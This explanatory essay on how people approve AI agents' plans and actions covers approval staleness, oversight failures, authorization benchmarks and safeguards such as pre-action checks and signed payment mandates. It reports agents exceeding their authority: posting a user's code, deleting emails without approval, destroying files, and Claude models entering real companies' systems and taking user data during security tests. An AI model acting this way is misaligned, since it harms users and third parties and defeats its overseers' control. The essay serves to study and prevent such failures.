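so a patch is costly if the model expects a lot of slip or if it is very unsure. Suppose the model expects 10 percent slip on a patch of sand, but its range runs from 5 to 65 percent. The cost is 0.6, the same as for a patch where it confidently expects 60 percent. The team tested the system on a replica rover on Earth, where a path planner could use these costs to steer around ground that looked flat and firm but might not be.

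## Software agents that carry out a plan approved earlier

An AI agent that sorts email, edits code or cancels orders, unlike a Mars rover, works in systems that other people and programs constantly change. It also often acts on approval given before anyone knew what it would find.

### Approving an action, a plan or a tool

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for agent developers, explains how to require approval for individual actions. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or only for certain inputs. When the agent tries to use that tool in a way that needs approval, for example to cancel an order, the software pauses the run. In the guide's sample program, a person then sees the tool's name and the proposed inputs, and answers yes or no.

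The person can also approve the tool for the rest of the run. Someone who does this when the agent asks to cancel order 1001 also allows it to cancel orders they have never seen. The software stores this permission with the run, so it still applies if someone saves the run and resumes it later.

When an agent uses a second agent as a tool, the person approves the call before the second agent has worked out what to do. The second agent's own tools can require approval later, but only if a developer has marked them. Otherwise, the first approval covers everything the second agent does.

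A paused run can wait a long time, and the guide explains how to store it in a database and shut down the server in the meantime. It also recommends saving a version number so that the right version of the agent's code resumes the run. The version number does not account for changes outside the agent. If an agent asks on Friday to cancel an order and a manager agrees on Monday, the order may already have shipped, but the request on the manager's screen will look the same as it did on Friday.

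Anthropic's Claude Code can also write a plan and wait for the user to accept it. In its manual mode it asks before running individual commands, and many users have written standing rules to avoid being asked. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had such a rule in June 2026. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower than the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere.

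In August 2026 Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default for most individual subscribers and small teams. In this mode, a second AI model checks the riskier actions in place of the user and blocks those that look dangerous. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user has in effect given a standing permission, and the second model determines which actions it covers.

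That decision is difficult. In Anthropic's earlier tests on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the checking model let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but also something that looked like consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Approving a plan leaves the same kind of gap, because a plan rarely lists every command needed to carry it out.

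### Seconds for the machine, minutes or hours for the person

In April 2026, Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks, such as managing files and using a browser, and timed the gap between each screenshot and the click or keystroke based on it. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. With so few tasks and so much spread, the true average could easily be two seconds higher or lower.

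Agents that call tools directly, without looking at a screen, can act sooner. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) used a simulated workplace chat system and measured an average of 1.70 seconds between a call that read information and the call that relied on it. They also examined 66 ordinary tasks in banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, the agent had to assume that something it had read earlier had not changed, as when it checks a calendar and then books a free slot.

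Neither measurement includes a person. If the agent has to ask before it acts, the approval's age is the machine's own delay plus the time the person takes to answer. Suppose a fact that matters to the approval changes at random, on average once in every period T. The probability that it has changed by the time the approval is t old is

1 − e^(−t/T)

The table uses Xu's average for the machine's part and invented times for the person's.

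| Person answers after | Age of the approval | Chance of change if T is an hour | Chance of change if T is a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No person involved | 6.5 seconds | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| 10 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes 6.5 seconds | 8% | 0.05% |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | over 99.9% | 5% |

When the person takes five minutes to approve the plan, the machine accounts for only 2 percent of the total delay, so a faster model would make almost no difference. It matters far more how quickly the facts change. An overnight wait is fine if the plan relies on a supplier's address, but far too long if it relies on the contents of a document that colleagues are editing.

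Carrying out a plan adds further delay. If an agent takes 6.5 seconds over each of 20 steps, the last step comes more than two minutes after the agent first looked at the screen, even if the person approved the plan instantly. The agent can keep its observations current by taking a new screenshot before every step, but the person has seen none of these new screenshots, so their approval is based on increasingly old information.

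### What people notice in a plan

A person can approve a bad plan even when the facts haven't changed. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card, booking a television repair and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant, which used the language model GPT-3.5, first wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into an action in a simulated environment.

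The experiment had four conditions. Some people could edit the plan, and others had to accept it as it was. In each group, some then checked every action and could correct or replace it, while others let the assistant run.

Three of the six plans had flaws. One kind of flaw arose because the assistant turns each main step into exactly one action, a rule the tutorial had explained to participants. A step such as "look up the debt and pay it off" reads well, but the assistant may look up the debt and never pay it.

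Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. He and colleagues counted that trust as *calibrated* in two cases:

- the person trusted the plan, and experts had given it the top rating of 5
- the person distrusted the plan, and experts had rated it below 5

By this measure, someone who trusted every plan without reading it would be right about half the time.

Taking part in planning and execution helped people repair flawed plans and wrong actions, so the assistant did better at the tasks. But it didn't make their trust better calibrated. He and colleagues think that plausible plans misled people into trusting the assistant when it was wrong. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

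The results are harder to interpret because the three flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier than the tasks with the three correct plans. A person who distrusted the credit card plan may have noticed the flaw or may have been nervous about the money. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. Newer ones presumably write better plans, though the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot.

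Anthropic's figures from real use suggest that people pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests to run a command. (An earlier Anthropic figure had users accepting 93 percent of commands.) A plan comes once and describes the whole job, while command requests can come dozens of times a day. But users may send a plan back because they have changed their minds or want something added, so the 39 percent doesn't show how many bad plans they catch.

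An acceptance rate of 97 percent for commands doesn't prove carelessness either, since most commands are harmless. Measuring carelessness requires showing people a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

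The testers weren't risking projects of their own, and Anthropic had a product to promote, so the comparison may overstate how well the machine did. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to either fact. The dangerous command was on the screen in plain text, and no forecast or delay was involved, so these failures were purely misjudgements by the overseer.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems flagged for review. When users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups of users may explain part of the gap.

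### How often agents go beyond their authority

Even a careful approval does little good if the agent then does something else. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the job, and which actions would go beyond the instruction.

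Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked an agent to find out why a program wouldn't compile and to consult an online forum. The user had only allowed the agent to read the forum, but it posted a reply from the user's account that included sensitive code. The agent then reported the correct fix, so a test of task completion would count the run as a success. The researchers left such unauthorized actions technically possible and made sure that the agent could finish the task without them.

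In tests of four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for the best combination of model, effort and program to 26.6 percent for the worst. More reasoning made no overall difference, and agents that completed the task exceeded their authority about as often as agents in general.

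The tasks come from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2 percent isn't an estimate for everyday use. But the researchers counted only the actions on each task's list, so they missed any other overstepping. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, and an agent that works for hours has more chances to overstep.

Agents could contact a simulated user at any time, and did so before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0 percent of those runs, compared with 21.6 percent of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may ask mainly where the limit is obvious. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went too far. A real user who accepts 97 percent of requests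 would refuse far fewer, giving the agent permission for things the user didn't really want.

The failures in this benchmark are changed actions, but they are compared with an instruction rather than a plan that the user has read step by step. An agent could stay within its authority and still skip half of an approved plan.

An agent can also keep to the permitted kind of action but continue for too long. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that treats this as a separate category. Each of its 648 test cases offers a laborious permitted route and a tempting shortcut, which may involve forbidden data or tools, a wider task than the user requested, or work beyond the intended period. Agents most often went wrong early, by collecting more data than they were allowed to. In a separate group of failures, agents later widened the task or continued after they should have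 stopped.

An agent can lose the instruction to wait for approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software apparently dropped the instruction when it condensed the conversation to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails without asking, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

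In OpenAI's scheme, the software enforces the pause. If a developer has marked the delete tool as needing approval, the run stops there even if the model no longer has the instruction in its memory.

### The folder that Gemini never created

In July 2025 Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that carries out typed commands on the user's computer, destroyed a user's files by acting on the predicted result of its previous step. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* identifies the user as Anuraag Gupta, a product manager. He published an account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, under the user name anuraag2601.

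Gupta, who isn't a professional programmer, had been experimenting with AI coding tools. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, he asked Gemini to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. Gemini correctly replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder, then moving the files. The command to create the folder failed, but Gemini started moving files as if the folder existed.

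Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which quotes a report by Mashable, adds that only the last file survived. A likely explanation is that some move commands rename a file to the destination folder's name when that folder doesn't exist. Each later file then gets the same name and replaces the one before it.

When Gupta asked what had happened, Gemini reviewed its commands and said it had failed him "completely and catastrophically". It also wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". Gemini inferred this afterwards and hadn't observed the failure.

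This was a forecast error rather than an outdated observation, because Gemini had never seen the new folder. The plan predicted that the folder would exist after the first step, and Gemini carried out the second step open loop, relying on that prediction. The error then changed the action. Gupta wanted Gemini to move his files, and the commands matched the plan, but they overwrote the files one after another.

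Asking Gupta to approve each command might not have helped. He would have seen a request to move a file into the new folder, which was what he wanted. Gemini hadn't predicted that files would be overwritten, so nobody asked him to approve that. Checking the disk after the first step would have revealed the problem before any file moved.

### The simulation that was connected to the internet

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. It described the first three in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and the fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

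All four incidents happened in exercises that an outside company had built. Claude's task in each was to break into a machine belonging to a fictional organisation and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and neither company knew. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. Claude worked for about 10 to 34 hours in each run, with no person taking part.

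As overseers, the people who set the exercises had in effect approved attacks on anything Claude could reach. They forecast that it could reach only simulated machines, which would have made the attacks harmless. They hadn't tested this forecast well enough, and it was wrong from the start. All four incidents therefore began with the overseers' forecast error, but the models departed from the exercise in different ways.

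Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library used by programmers worldwide. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then concluded that everything was simulated and explained away nearly all later evidence to the contrary.

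To see how strong that evidence was, Anthropic showed the same computer outputs one at a time to other copies of the model, without the history of the run. These copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1 percent of incoming evidence that way during the run. The model kept receiving new observations, which usually correct a forecast, but it interpreted them to fit the forecast.

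Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. The fictional company in its exercise had almost the same name as a real one. The model recognised that it had reached a real company's system but still downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Anthropic later replayed the run up to various points and questioned the model. In 89 percent of its answers the model said that the company was real, and in 75 percent it said that it had permission to use the system. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted.

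In the incident with an unreleased research model, the approval also outlasted its target. The machine the model had permission to attack shut down after only 24 hours. The model then moved on to neighbouring systems, which belonged to other organisations, and stopped after it recognised a real company's name. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of cases.

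An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this. It tried seven more times during the run, and also entered an outside organisation's system and read someone's personal information.

| Model | What the model did | How the approval fell short, besides the overseers' forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Treated real systems as simulated | The model made a forecast error of its own |
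| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it had permission | Changed action |
| Research model | Lost its target and moved on to other systems | Stale observation by the overseers, then changed action |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Lost its target, failed to stop, and entered another system | Stale observation by the overseers, then changed action |

During the runs, no model asked for approval before going beyond the exercise, so no overseer misjudged a request. The early version of Opus 4.6 came closest to asking, but it was trying to stop and had no way to reach a person.

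In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had concluded instead that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is also investigating.

Anthropic's replays also show that a change to the instructions might have stopped the research model. When Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

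Information about permission had the largest effect on Opus 4.7. In replays, the model acted against the real company's system 69 percent of the time. Adding a record that showed the company was real barely changed the rate, to 67 percent. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut it to 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions only read information. An explicit prohibition from the person running the exercise cut it to zero. An approval that described the world accurately but did not state its own limits would therefore have done little to restrain this model.

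Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a reminder that only the systems named in the task were part of the exercise. The timing of this reminder affected whether the model stopped, and the table shows how often it did.

| Model's turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The replays began close to harmful actions, after the model had already taken many steps, so it might follow a limit more reliably early in a task. But these runs lasted more than a thousand actions, and the reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns. An overseer who states the limits once, while approving a long plan, can't count on the agent still observing them near the end.

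In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time.

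## Tying an approval to conditions that are checked before acting

An agent may stop following a limit that appears only in its instructions, as Claude Mythos 5 often did within three turns of a reminder. It is safer to attach the limits to the approval and have a separate program check them just before the agent acts. Take the manager who agrees on Monday to a request that an agent made on Friday to cancel an order. The approval could carry these conditions:

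| Part of the approval | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | Order 1001 |
| Exact action | Cancel it and refund $84 to the original card |
| Facts relied on | The order has not shipped, and the customer still wants to cancel |
| Expiry | Monday, 6 p.m. |
| If a condition fails | Leave the order alone and ask again, showing what has changed |

Naming the object and the action keeps a "yes" to cancelling order 1001 from becoming permission to cancel order 1002. Listing the facts behind the approval guards against a stale observation. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, similarly recommends that developers tie each standing permission to a specific command, resource or pattern of inputs, and have people reconfirm the riskier ones at set intervals. It also advises against relying on a language model to decide which actions need approval,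 because the text an agent reads could manipulate the model into rating a dangerous action as harmless.

In the notation introduced earlier, let C(s, a′) = 1 if every condition holds when the machine acts. The worth of the approval becomes

P( A(s, a′) = 1 | A(ŝ, a) = 1 and C(s, a′) = 1 )

In the earlier worked example, an overseer approved 855 good proposals and 20 bad ones. At the highest expiry rate, 211 of the good ones went bad before the machine acted. If the conditions catch 190 of those 211, the machine carries out 685 proposals, of which 41 are bad. The bad share falls from 26 to 6 percent. The 20 proposals that were bad from the start still go through, because nothing about them has changed.

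### Comparing version numbers

Terraform, a HashiCorp program, sets up servers and networks from a written description. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform normally starts a plan by reading the real infrastructure, then lists the changes that would make it match the description. A team can save this plan, review it and apply it later.

Terraform also keeps its own record of the infrastructure, called the *state*. A forum answer to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains how Terraform uses this record to check a saved plan. Each version of the record has a serial number that rises each time and a label that identifies the series of versions. The saved plan includes both. When someone applies the plan, Terraform fetches the latest record and stops unless both match exactly.

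Suppose Anna saves a plan when the record is at number 41, and Ben then applies a different plan, which moves the record to 42. Terraform rejects Anna's plan, even if Ben's change was unrelated to hers. She has to make a new plan and get it reviewed, which is inconvenient but does no damage.

The check misses any change Ben makes to a server through the cloud provider's website. The server is different, but the record is still at 41, so Anna's plan passes. HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation* calls such a mismatch between the record and the real infrastructure *drift*. A practitioner's guide, *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021), describes a saved plan to change a server from size "micro" to "medium". The server was then set to "small" outside Terraform. Terraform doesn't read the infrastructure again when it applies a saved plan, so it made the server "medium" without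 detecting the change. That was harmless, but if a colleague had moved the server to a much larger size to handle a rush of visitors, the same plan would presumably have shrunk it without warning.

A team can avoid this by applying changes without a saved plan. Terraform then reads the infrastructure again, makes a new plan and asks someone to approve it, so a person has to be present. HashiCorp intends saved plans mainly for automated systems, where nobody is present to approve a new plan.

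A version number is a reliable check only when every change updates it. A database can ensure this by increasing the number on every write, but Terraform can't, because people can change the servers without going through it.

### Looking again just before acting

A web page usually has no version number to compare, so an agent has to check the page itself. In *Atomicity for Agents* (March 2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites that changed while the agent was deciding what to do. Some changes altered the layout, such as a pop-up that covered the link the agent was about to click. Others changed a value. For example, an agent told to pay at most $600 for a ticket saw a price of $500, which rose to $700 before it clicked. In others, something expired, such as a one-time password.

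All ten agents failed on changed values and expired items. Three resisted the pop-ups and shifting layouts because they selected a link by its identity in the page's code rather than its position on the screen. Selecting by identity didn't help with the ticket, because the "buy" button was still the right button.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents. While the agent decides, the browser records changes to the page's text, structure and layout. Just before the agent acts, a program reads this record and, if it shows any change, cancels the action and alerts the user. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the check and in none with it, even though the researchers ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. A written warning to watch out for page changes made no measurable difference.

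The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It shortened the time in which an unnoticed change could do harm from about 10 seconds, the assumed time for a decision, to a measured 0.13 seconds. If relevant changes occur at random, once an hour on average, the chance of one during that time falls from 0.3 percent to less than 0.004 percent per action.

These results give little indication of how often the check would interrupt an agent needlessly, because every test case contained a harmful change. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless updates can trigger it. Suppose a news site makes one such update every 20 seconds on average. A 10-second decision would then end in a cancelled action 39 percent of the time, and a 20-step task would almost never finish without an interruption. Cancelling also only partly solves the problem when a password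 expires, because the user still isn't logged in.

The remaining 0.13 seconds exist because the check and the click are separate operations. A participant in the forum discussion *Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows* recommends that the system carrying out the action enforce the condition in the same step. A shop's database can do this with a single command that cancels order 1001 only if its status is still "not shipped". Browsers have no general equivalent. Jiang and colleagues propose one, in which the agent submits a click together with a condition and the browser clicks only if the condition holds.

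### Working ahead on a guess

An agent is idle while it waits for a person or a slow program. With *speculative execution*, it guesses the answer and starts the next steps, but lets the results take effect only if the guess was right. Computer processors have long used the same method to avoid idle time.

In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used a fast model to predict what a slower one would do next. The predictions were correct up to 55 percent of the time, and the agents finished up to 20 percent sooner. People count as another slow component in this framework, so an agent could in principle prepare a refund while a manager is still reading the request.

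But if the manager takes five minutes to approve, the prepared work is five minutes old and may be out of date. Newer systems therefore check more than whether the guess was right. In *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the agent works ahead in an isolated copy of its files. It keeps the result only if the main model chooses the same action and the official files haven't changed since they were copied.

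That check rejects the work if any file has changed, even an irrelevant one. The system that Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *TomasuLLM* instead traces which files each command reads. Before a result counts, the system checks that:

- the main model has asked for the same action
- the files the command read have not changed
- the recorded output is intact
- the command's effects can still be applied to the official files

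In one run, the system tested a program file for errors ahead of time, and the main agent then edited that file. The system threw the early result away and ran the test again.

| System | What must match | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | The guessed action | Up to 20% |
| AOSpec | The action and the version of the files | 12–33% |
| Yu and colleagues | The action, the files read, the output and the effects | 21–26% |

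The AOSpec figures come from replaying recorded runs, while Yu and colleagues ran their agents live. They also audited 4,010 decisions about whether to accept a result and found no wrong acceptances, which puts the true rate below 0.075 percent with 95 percent confidence. Separately, they hid 20 dependencies of a kind the checks could miss, and the system accepted none of the affected results.

Guessing several steps ahead is much harder than guessing one. In the AOSpec study, 20.9 percent of one-step guesses were exact matches, compared with 2.4 percent of three-step chains and 1.2 percent of five-step chains. Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*, avoid the need for a full match by accepting a whole chain as soon as its first step matches. Compared with working one step at a time, this cut running time by 18.6 percent on one benchmark and 44.9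 percent on another, with slightly fewer completed tasks on the second. The later steps take effect although the main model never chose them. An overseer who approved a plan after reading only its first line would take the same risk.

An isolated copy doesn't help with an action that affects the outside world. Ye and colleagues restrict guessing to steps that the agent can undo, and give deleting records and placing orders as examples where guessing does harm. The system in *Speculate with Memory* (2026) runs an action early only if its type is on a fixed list of read-only actions. Yu and colleagues don't run irreversible steps early, or any step whose effects they can't trace. So an agent can look up the order and draft the refund early, but it must wait for the manager's approval before issuing the refund.

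### How much forecast error to tolerate

A condition can also concern something the machine can only predict, such as where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The prediction will never be exactly right, so the approval needs a limit on the error. Tube control assumes a firm limit on disturbances. *Conformal prediction* instead uses past errors to derive a limit that holds with a chosen probability.

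Suppose a delivery robot has made 99 such predictions, and the overseer wants a limit that the next error has a 90 percent chance of staying within. The overseer sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as the limit. If that error is 0.8 metres, the overseer can approve routes that stay at least 0.8 metres from where the robot expects people to be.

The reasoning is simple. If the next error arises in the same way as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 errors. It is within the limit if it takes one of the first 90 places, so the probability is 90/100. In general, with n past errors and a target probability of 1 − α, the limit is the error with rank

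k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the model doesn't have to be good, although a bad model will produce a uselessly large limit. For a 99 percent target, 99 past errors are just enough, and the limit is the largest of them.

The 90 percent is an average, both over the sets of 99 errors that the robot might have collected and over the situations it meets. The limit from one particular set will typically hold in 87 to 93 percent of later cases. The differences between situations can be far greater. Suppose 90 percent of the robot's past predictions were for quiet pavements, where the limit holds 95 percent of the time, and 10 percent were for street crossings, where people turn unexpectedly and it holds only 45 percent of the time. The average is

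0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

Now the robot gets a planner that looks for the shortest route, and 60 percent of its predictions are for crossings. The average becomes

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.65

The guarantee fails even though the pedestrians and the model have not changed, because the planner's choices take the robot into different situations from those in which it collected the errors.

Choosing among forecasts weakens the guarantee further. Suppose the planner picks the route that looks best from five equally good ones. It will pick the route with the largest error, meaning the amount by which the forecast overrates the route. That error is within the limit only if all five errors are. If each has a 90 percent chance of being within the limit and the errors are independent, the probability is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent.

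Engineers can collect new errors from the routes the planner chooses. A limit based on these errors may change the planner's choices, for example by ruling out narrow gaps, in which case they have to collect errors again. The robot can also adjust the limit as it goes, raising it by 9 centimetres after each error that exceeds it and lowering it by 1 centimetre after each error that doesn't. The limit can stay steady only if about one error in ten exceeds it, whatever situations the robot meets. This controls the failure rate over many predictions but doesn't guarantee anything about the next crossing.

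### Choosing an expiry time

Some facts are impractical to keep checking, and others are left off the list of conditions. Giving the approval an expiry time limits the damage if either kind changes. By the earlier formula for random changes, an approval of age t is still sound with probability e^(−t/T), where T is the average time between changes. If T is one hour, the probability is 92 percent after 5 minutes and 37 percent after an hour.

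If an approval expires very quickly, the agent has to keep asking for a new one. Suppose an agent works all day under a permission that the overseer has to renew. As invented figures, let each renewal cost $1 of the overseer's time, and let the agent do $32 of damage for every hour it works on outdated facts.

| Permission expires after | Still sound at expiry | Share of time outdated | Renewals in 8 hours | Total cost per hour |
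|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 4% | 96 | $13.30 |
| 15 minutes | 78% | 12% | 32 | $7.70 |
| 1 hour | 37% | 37% | 8 | $12.80 |
| 8 hours | 0.03% | 87% | 1 | $28.10 |

For short expiry times, the cheapest choice is approximately

√(2cT/h)

where c is the cost of a renewal and h is the damage per hour. Here it comes to a quarter of an hour. Because of the square root, an approval should last half as long if changes come four times as often.

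The table assumes that the overseer reads the 96th request as carefully as the first. Anthropic's testers became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after 50 or more requests. With a five-minute expiry, the overseer would reach the 50th request after about four hours, so very short expiry times are probably worse than they look here.

Many changes also happen at predictable times. If a shop updates its prices at midnight, an approval that relies on a price should expire at midnight, whether someone gave it in the morning or at 11:55 p.m.

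### Approving a purchase in advance

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts several of these conditions into a signed document called a *mandate*. It lets a user approve a purchase before anyone knows exactly what the agent will buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the procedure for a user who will be away:

1. The shopping agent drafts limits on the purchase, and a screen that no language model controls shows them to the user.
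2. The user signs the limits. This *open mandate* includes the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use it.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed statement of its contents.
4. The agent signs a *closed mandate* for exactly that basket and sends it along with the open one.
5. The merchant checks the basket against the user's limits, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment. If either check fails, the purchase does not go through.

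Ordinary code has to check the conditions, even if a company uses a language model for the rest of its work. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of limit. They cover the payee, the payment method, the firm that initiates the payment, the amount, the total budget, the date, how often the agent may reuse the mandate, and which shopping mandate it belongs to. In the published example, a user allows a payment of up to $200 to one merchant within an hour, and the agent signs for $199 thirteen seconds later.

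None of these eight limits covers the user's reasons for buying. If someone authorises a concert ticket because a friend is coming, the mandate stays valid even if the friend cancels. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but each needs a precise rule that a merchant or payment company can evaluate, and neither knows the friend's plans. A $200 limit also doesn't prevent the agent from paying $199 for something that costs $120 elsewhere.

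The mandates are also meant to settle disputes. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, points out that current payment systems assume a person is present at the checkout. If nobody is there, a signed mandate can show what the user allowed, but not whether the user understood it.

Adoption is at an early stage. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026 and released version 0.2, which introduced purchases made while the user is absent (Nawrocki, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, 2026). An alliance working group is to develop the protocol further. In July 2026, Lumar's *AP2* rated adoption as "early pilots" with a flat trend, and described the named adopters as running trials or keeping the feature behind a switch. Lumar is a software vendor, so this is weak evidence. AP2 also works with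 the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a broader standard for online shopping, but only if both the business and the shopping platform declare support for AP2, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

### Facts that nobody listed

The friend's cancellation illustrates a general objection, that conditions protect only against changes someone thought to list. Terraform has the same limitation. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* states that the program can't detect drift in resources it doesn't manage. If a colleague adds a second network by hand, Terraform won't detect it, even if the network affects the servers in the plan.

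Checking every fact would catch such changes, but it would also raise many false alarms. Suppose relevant facts change once an hour on average and irrelevant ones 50 times an hour. After five minutes, a check on everything would fail 99 percent of the time, although a relevant fact would have changed in only 8 percent of cases. An overseer who gets that many false alarms will soon approve the renewals without reading them. Participants in the forum discussion recommend listing the facts that matter to each step, and they accept that too short a list will miss relevant changes.

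Software can write part of the list. Yu and colleagues' system records every file a command reads, as well as any file it looks for and doesn't find, so programmers don't have to list these files in advance. But the trace records what the machine relied on, which may differ from what the overseer relied on. For example, a manager might approve a refund because she remembers a phone call with the customer, and the trace won't include that call if no file mentions it.

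A question on the approval form, such as "What would change your mind?", could bring out some of these reasons, but the manager would have to think of them and someone would have to find a way to check them. For the rest, the overseer can limit the damage from a mistake with an early expiry, a cap on the amount or a delay during which anyone can cancel. The overseer can set these limits without knowing in advance what will go wrong.

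The objection is stronger when the planner knows the conditions and searches for plans that meet them. It may then find plans that pass every check and still defeat the purpose, like the action sequences that left a convincing fake diamond in the vault. Adding conditions makes such plans rarer but can't rule them out.

### When stopping is not safe

When a condition fails or nobody answers, the usual fallback is to do nothing. AWS recommends blocking the operation in most such cases, after trying other reviewers. This makes sense for an action that hasn't begun, such as cancelling order 1001.

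Stopping halfway through a plan can be the worst choice. An agent that moves a website to a new server might switch off the old one, find that a condition has failed, and stop before it switches on the new one, leaving the site offline. According to the forum discussion, a failed check can stop further steps but doesn't undo earlier ones, such as sending notifications. The agent needs a separate way to repair each kind of effect, and some effects can't be repaired.

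Reordering the steps can reduce the problem. If the agent starts the new server, tests it and only then switches off the old one, it can stop at any point and leave the website running. The most important check comes just before the agent switches off the old server, and an overseer could require re-approval at that point.

Physical machines often can't stop without creating a new danger. A truck that halts in a motorway lane may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent, so Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull off the road. An insulin pump that shuts down whenever a sensor reading looks doubtful lets glucose rise. A preset delivery rate may be safer, and it works as a fallback because it doesn't depend on the sensor.

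Sometimes the fallback should be to go ahead. Suppose an approval to pay a bill has just expired after five minutes, the overseer can't be reached, and there is an 8 percent chance that the facts have changed. If a wrong payment would cost $1,000, paying has an expected loss of $80. The agent should then wait if the penalty for paying late is $20, but pay if it is $200. The overseer ought to choose the fallback when giving the approval, because an agent that makes this calculation itself is extending its own permission.

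A fallback also has to work when the agent needs it. In Anthropic's security exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not end its task because of faulty software.
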